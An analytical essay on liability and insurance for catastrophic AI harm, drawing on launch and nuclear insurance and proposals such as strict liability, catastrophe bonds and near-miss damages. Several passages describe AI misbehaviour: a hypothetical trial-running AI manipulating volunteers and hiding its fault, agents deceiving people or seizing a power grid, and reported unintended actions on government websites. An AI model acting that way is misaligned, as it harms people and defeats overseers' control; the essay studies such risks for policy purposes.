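The simplest legal minimum is a fixed sum. Nearly every US state requires car owners to carry liability insurance, as AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out, and state law sets the amount. Fixed sums are easy to enforce but go out of date. The $750,000 minimum for most US interstate trucking firms dates from the 1980s, and consumer prices have roughly tripled since. Other laws use a formula. Oil-spill treaties base a shipowner's required cover on the size of the ship. US nuclear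 rules start from the most cover that insurers will sell, and US space-launch rules start from an official estimate of the worst plausible loss.

### Space launch

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches and calculates a "maximum probable loss" for them. Its regulation, *Financial Responsibility for Licensed and Permitted Activities* (eCFR), defines this as the greatest reasonably expected loss from injury or property damage. Losses to the public count if their probability is at least one in 10 million, while the threshold for government property and personnel is one in 100,000.

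Suppose a launch has a one-in-a-million chance of costing the public $60 million or more, a one-in-10-million chance of costing $180 million or more, and a one-in-100-million chance of costing $2 billion or more. The maximum probable loss is the one-in-10-million figure, $180 million. The $2 billion accident could still happen, and the FAA's *Financial Responsibility* page warns that the estimate is not the maximum possible loss.

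The launch company then has to buy $180 million of liability insurance or prove that it can pay another way. The required insurance for claims by the public is capped at $500 million or the most that insurers worldwide will sell at a reasonable cost, whichever is less. The cap for government property is $100 million. If Congress approves the money, the federal government can pay the public's claims above the required insurance, up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, or about $4 billion today. In the example, the insurer would pay $180 million of a $2 billion accident and the government would pay the other $1.82 billion.

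The government's layer rises with inflation, but the $500 million ceiling on the insurers' layer does not. The most that insurers could have to bear has therefore fallen from a quarter of the two layers combined in 1989 to about a ninth now.

The regulation also controls the policy's wording. The insurer must pay from the first dollar, unless the company has set aside money for the deductible. It can't refuse a claim because the company broke a condition of the policy or missed a premium. A rule for AI agents would need a similar clause. Otherwise, a victim could go unpaid because an operator failed to keep the logs its policy required.

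The FAA's cut-off would be too lenient for most agents, because it applies to a single launch and agents run far more often than rockets fly. With a cut-off of one in 10 million per run, an operator with 200,000 runs a year would suffer a loss above its cover about once in 50 years. Reducing that to once in 200 years would require a cut-off of one in 40 million. Testing alone could not establish such a low probability, since by the rule of three it would take 120 million runs without a loss that large.

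The FAA can model where debris might fall and how many people live there, and it doesn't rely on counting past accidents either. A regulator could similarly start from an agent's permissions. The payments agent with a $25,000 daily cap could lose at most $100,000 over a weekend, so a regulator could require that much cover without knowing how likely the loss is. This wouldn't work for an agent that can run code anywhere on the internet, because nobody can list what it might damage.

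### Nuclear power

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 divides the cost of a US reactor accident into layers. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, owners buy $500 million of private liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, owners pay an equal share of the excess for each reactor they have in the scheme, up to about $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. With 95 reactors, this second layer can provide about $15 billion (Trout and colleagues give an older figure of about $13 billion). Owners may also owe a 5% surcharge.

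| Cost of the accident | Private insurers pay | Reactor owners pay together | No guaranteed payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | $0 | $0 |
| $3 billion | $500 million | $2.5 billion, or $26 million per reactor | $0 |
| $20 billion | $500 million | $15.8 billion, or $166 million per reactor | $3.7 billion |

The Act limits the industry's liability to these two layers. Trout and colleagues describe the government as paying for a third layer, but Congress has promised only to decide whether victims need more relief. That promise could matter because compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has passed ¥10 trillion, or more than $60 billion, about four times what the two US layers would provide.

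The second layer ties up no capital in advance, because owners pay only after an accident. But victims depend on the owners' solvency and may have to wait, since the owners pay in annual instalments, as the American Nuclear Society notes. The insurance layer can pay much faster. During the Three Mile Island accident, adjusters advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes.

The government's role has shrunk. In 1957 insurers offered $60 million per reactor and the government promised another $500 million. As more reactors opened, Congress replaced that promise with the industry's shared layer. Private cover has since risen to $500 million, but this is less than the 1957 amount after inflation, which is about $670 million in today's money. A law that sets the minimum at whatever insurers will sell can therefore leave it almost unchanged in real terms for decades. For AI, such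 a rule would currently set the minimum at about $50 million, the highest limit on a standalone policy.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to advanced AI. Critics object that nuclear weapons face physical constraints and central control, and the paper replies that it is comparing AI with power stations. But power stations are also large, few and fixed in place, while a developer can run thousands of copies of an agent.

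### Layers for AI agents

Trout and colleagues suggest a similar structure for AI, with a rough threshold of $50 billion. They expect private markets to struggle with losses in the low tens of billions but still pay them. They describe losses above $50 billion, such as those from a collapse of critical infrastructure or a biological attack, as "societal-scale" and almost uninsurable without the state.

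Suppose a faulty model update harms the customers of 800 large operators, each with $2.5 million in stakes and deductibles and $10 million of insurance. The sizes of the two upper layers are invented.

| Layer | Who pays | What would set its size |
|---|---|---|
| First $2 billion | Operators | The stake that deters theft and makes care worthwhile |
| Next $8 billion | Operators' insurers | What each agent can reach, up to the limits that insurers sell |
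| Next $40 billion | Model providers, through a shared pool | The largest loss that one model could cause, up to what providers can afford |
| Next $100 billion | Government | What the legislature will promise |

A loss of $30 billion would use up the first two layers and half of the third. A loss of $120 billion would cost the government $70 billion. A loss of $400 billion would leave victims with $250 billion unpaid, unless the legislature voted for more compensation.

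The third layer would be much harder to fill than its nuclear equivalent, because there are few large model providers. To cover the full $40 billion, five equal members would each owe $8 billion, about 50 times what a reactor owes. If the provider at fault went bankrupt, the other four would owe $10 billion each. They might also be short of money, because a disaster that large would probably drive customers and investors away from all of them.

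The $50 billion line is a reasonable starting point, but insurers' willingness to cover a risk also depends on their experience pricing it. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost about $56 billion in lives and property in today's money. Insurers then excluded terrorism from many policies, which halted construction projects and grounded aircraft until the government stepped in. Hurricane Ian cost insurers roughly $50 billion in 2022, and they kept selling windstorm cover. They had priced hurricanes for decades but had barely priced terrorism before the attacks, and AI catastrophes are more like terrorism in this respect.

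### Strict and industry-wide liability

The third layer needs a law that makes model providers pay. Under strict liability, a firm owes compensation for harm from a dangerous activity even if it took reasonable care. Courts already apply this rule to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that they should apply it to the most advanced AI. He points out that if someone bypasses a model's safeguards and runs a huge scam, a provider that ran all the standard safety tests would probably not be liable for negligence. Courts ask whether the tests were adequate by current standards, but rarely whether the firm should have released the model at all.

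The Future of Life Institute's second model bill would make providers of frontier models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove a defect, and a provider could not defend itself by saying the model acted on its own. Everyone in the chain of frontier development would be liable for the full amount.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, also favours strict liability but would place it on the model provider alone for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Insurers would then know whose policy had to pay, and several of them would not have to hold capital against the same claim. However, an operator could give an agent reckless permissions and leave the provider to pay for the damage. Contracts can partly fix this by letting a provider that has paid the victims recover money from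 the operator.

Trout would also cap the liability. He argues that bankruptcy already limits what any company pays, so requiring insurance up to a cap far above the company's assets would make it pay for more of the risk. If a provider worth $20 billion had to insure $50 billion of liability, its premium would reflect $30 billion of harm it could otherwise ignore. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make anyone more careful, though it might make them reduce their activity.

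Weil rejects the nuclear cap as a model for AI. He argues that it makes sense for compensating victims but not for reducing catastrophic risk, and that regulators know how to make a reactor safe but not how to make advanced AI safe. Both arguments have force but depend on different facts. Trout's cap is better than bankruptcy if insurers will sell cover up to it. If they sell only $1 billion, a $50 billion cap lets the $20 billion company keep ignoring most of the harm.

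Another proposal would make the rest of the industry pay what a bankrupt provider can't, which would give each company a reason to watch its rivals. But careful companies would have to pay for careless ones, and they may have little power to inspect a competitor's models.

### A mutual insurer and catastrophe bonds

Model providers could insure each other by forming a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Trout and colleagues think this is a promising way to raise money that ordinary insurers won't commit. Any surplus would belong to the members. They would also share the benefit of safety research that no single company wants to fund alone.

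The main precedent is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which reactor owners set up to insure their own plants. It requires members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors visit plants and share good practice. The institute once sent a utility's board and the regulator a record of the warnings the utility had ignored, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer left as a result.

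AI companies would find such openness harder. Most US reactor owners of that period were regional monopolies that lost nothing by sharing safety lessons, while model providers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. A mutual run by the largest companies could also set entry terms that new rivals can't meet. With so few members, it would spread risk badly if their models shared a flaw.

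Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the industry. Suppose an insurer sells $200 million of bonds and puts the money in a trust. Investors earn the safe rate of interest plus 10 percentage points, or an extra $20 million a year. If a defined AI catastrophe happens before the bonds mature, the trust uses the money to pay claims and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get it back. Because the trust holds the cash from the start, paying claims doesn't depend on the investors' finances at the time of the catastrophe.

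That security is expensive. If the yearly chance of the catastrophe is 2%, the insurer pays $20 million for protection with an expected value of $4 million. Such bonds make up about 0.5% of cyber cover. Covering the $40 billion layer with them would take most of a market that totalled less than $60 billion in 2025.

AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes a dispute over whether insurance can price the risks of advanced AI at all. Catastrophe bonds are one suggested answer, and their price could reveal how large investors think the risk is. But investors know far less about a model than its provider does, and Trout and colleagues accept that someone would still have to do the expensive work of assessing it. It could also be hard to tell whether a bond's trigger had been met, because experts might argue for years over whether a model caused a blackout, whereas a hurricane's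 wind speed is easy to measure. Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes don't usually move share prices, but an AI catastrophe would.

### State cover in return for safety

Governments already bear much of the largest risks because none can credibly promise to ignore disaster victims. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) concludes from nuclear accidents that only governments can reliably guarantee full compensation beyond private capacity. A government that promises the money in advance can ask for something in return, such as security requirements or a fee. Promising it without asking for anything can make things worse, because companies keep the profits from a risky model while taxpayers bear the losses. Trout and colleagues call the US terrorism insurance programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful.

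Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a compulsory federal scheme in which companies would pay a risk-based fee before training any model above a certain size. The government would estimate how much harm each disaster would do, and experts, including the companies' own, would estimate its probability. The older nuclear indemnity fee depended only on a plant's maximum power, so operators did not pay less for being safer.

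Experts who work for the companies have a reason to understate the danger. Trout would reward honesty with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of everyone else's. It pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Suppose 40% of experts say that a model has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but on average they predicted that 25% would say so. Those who said yes score

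ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47

and those who said no score ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. In theory, honesty pays best for each expert who believes that most of the others are honest. Trout would also leave a company's own answer out of the calculation of its fee, fine collusion and reward whistleblowers.

The method rewards experts for giving their honest estimates, but those estimates can all be wrong. A one-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion payout implies a fee of $100 million, while a one-in-100 chance implies $1 billion, and there are too few past disasters to tell which is right. The scheme would still make a company pay something for the risk, which is better than a free guarantee if the estimates are even roughly right.

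The fees would help pay for safety research through "quadratic financing", which gives more public money to projects with many backers. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four companies give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million, but if one company gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. This favours research that several companies find useful. A company could also get more public money by splitting its contribution among friendly partners, so the government would have to police that.

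*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) recommends that Congress prepare a layered backstop but introduce it in stages. Staging makes sense because a full guarantee now would remove much of the pressure on companies to build the private layers first.

### Damages for near misses

All these schemes pay after a catastrophe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil takes the view that most of the expected harm from AI lies in events too large for anyone to compensate, so he would make companies pay before such an event happens. When a system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages, a sum beyond the victim's own loss, for the larger risk.

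His example is an AI system that runs a drug trial. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. Nobody told it to deceive anyone. A more capable system with the same fault might hide the fault until it could do much greater damage, so the company would pay for the volunteers' injuries and for having risked that greater damage.

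The size of the damages depends on how many near misses, or "warning shots", happen for each catastrophe. If a catastrophe would cost H and N near misses precede it on average, each near miss has to cost the company about

H/N

If damages for a $1 trillion catastrophe are spread evenly over 1,000 near misses, each near miss carries $1 billion in damages, which a large company could pay. With only 10 near misses, each carries $100 billion. If a court can collect at most $10 billion in one case, damages can cover a catastrophe of up to $10 trillion when there are 1,000 near misses, but only $100 billion when there are 10.

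Trout has four objections. Using punitive damages in this way would be unprecedented and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Harms that reliably signal a catastrophic risk may be hard to find. Courts would estimate the link inconsistently and miss much of the available information. And companies might decide that good lawyers are a better investment than safety. The third is the most serious, because a jury would have to estimate N with even less evidence than an underwriter has.

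A company could also prevent the small harms that serve as warnings without reducing the catastrophic risk. Weil concedes this in a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He proposes basing the damages largely on how much preventing the small harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If a company can stop an agent's small deceptions without making it any less likely to seize control of a power grid, the company should owe little in extra damages for those deceptions. This is right in principle, but the court would need to know a great deal about why the model misbehaved.

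Large damages would also discourage companies from reporting near misses. Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on government websites, and it might have been slower to do so if each action could have cost it $1 billion. Weil's plan would therefore need to make reporting compulsory and penalize concealment heavily.

### Should insurance be compulsory?

One argument for requiring insurance is that victims can't collect from a company that has neither assets nor insurance. Another is that an insurer has its own money at risk, which gives it a reason to assess risk carefully. Car insurers, for example, fund independent crash ratings because they pay for the crashes. AI Frontiers contrasts an insurer, which pays if it misjudges a company, with a private verifier that the company hires to approve its safety.

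Trout adds that the companies that move fastest are probably those that most underestimate the danger. Suppose a company thinks its yearly chance of causing a $10 billion loss is one in 1,000, while insurers think it is one in 100. Without insurance, the company acts as if the risk costs it $10 million a year. If insurance were compulsory, insurers would charge it at least $100 million a year. Compulsory insurance also prevents adverse selection, because the safest companies can't opt out.

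Critics worry about new companies, because a premium of $100 million that a giant could afford would bankrupt a start-up. Trout replies that the industry tends towards monopoly anyway. That may be true of model providers but not of the thousands of firms that build or run agents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours a mandate only for catastrophic risks, which would exempt most of those firms. Weil wants the required cover to rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026), which hosted a talk by him in February.

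Moral hazard is a better objection, but it has less force if inspectors can examine the models and the premium follows what they find.

A market with only a few customers may also have only one seller. American Nuclear Insurers is the only pool that writes US nuclear liability cover. Trout sees this as an advantage because a pool without rivals can demand safety measures and pay for research without losing business. But if a single AI pool overestimated the danger, it could shut down a safe company, and if it underestimated the danger, no competing insurer would expose the mistake. A regulator would have to oversee the pool's prices and hear appeals.

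A legal minimum that is too low can give false comfort. In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, with compensation of up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage, but the proposal never became law. California requires firms that test self-driving cars to have $5 million in insurance, a bond or their own funds. That would cover most road accidents but only a sixth of the $30 million payments error in the earlier example.

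Recent US proposals have focused on who is liable, which doesn't ensure that the liable party can pay. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new safety rules, but legal experts told her that existing law may be too weak. California's 2025 frontier AI law requires large companies to report risks and safeguards. However, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, note that it caps financial penalties at $1 million and, unlike an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, doesn't focus on liability for harm.

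An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead limit lawsuits against developers over harms such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The limit would protect only developers that had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Such a law would undermine the third layer, because a pool of model providers has nothing to pay if its members aren't liable.

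Compulsory cover is easiest to justify for harm to strangers, who never agreed to the risk, and for agents whose permissions allow large losses. A sensible minimum would depend on what the agent can access, rise automatically with inflation, and start below the amount that would drive careful small firms out of the market. Requiring model providers to carry far more cover than insurers will sell would amount to a ban unless an industry pool or the government supplied the rest.

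### Losses that nobody can pay for

Some losses are too large even for a government to absorb. Trout and colleagues estimate the direct health losses from COVID-19 in the US at more than $10 trillion, about a third of what the country now produces in a year. A government could borrow to compensate people, but it would have to repay the debt by taxing the same population. Compensation would shift some of the burden from those who lost most to those who lost less, without restoring what the country as a whole had lost.

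In the most extreme case, which some experts think is possible, advanced AI could cause human extinction. No stake, however large, could then compensate victims, because no claimant, court, insurer or treasury would remain. A larger stake would also add little deterrence, since a company's owners would already lose everything they have, including their lives.

Only charges that companies pay before the largest losses occur can influence them. Trout's training fee would work as a tax on danger even if nobody could ever claim, and companies would pay Weil's damages after smaller failures. Either could persuade a company to delay a risky model. But a company that is confident or rich enough can pay and go ahead, and the damages do little if no smaller failure comes before the catastrophic one. Where such warnings are unlikely, Weil suggests considering a system like US drug approval, in which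 a regulator can refuse to let a company release the model, however much it is willing to pay.
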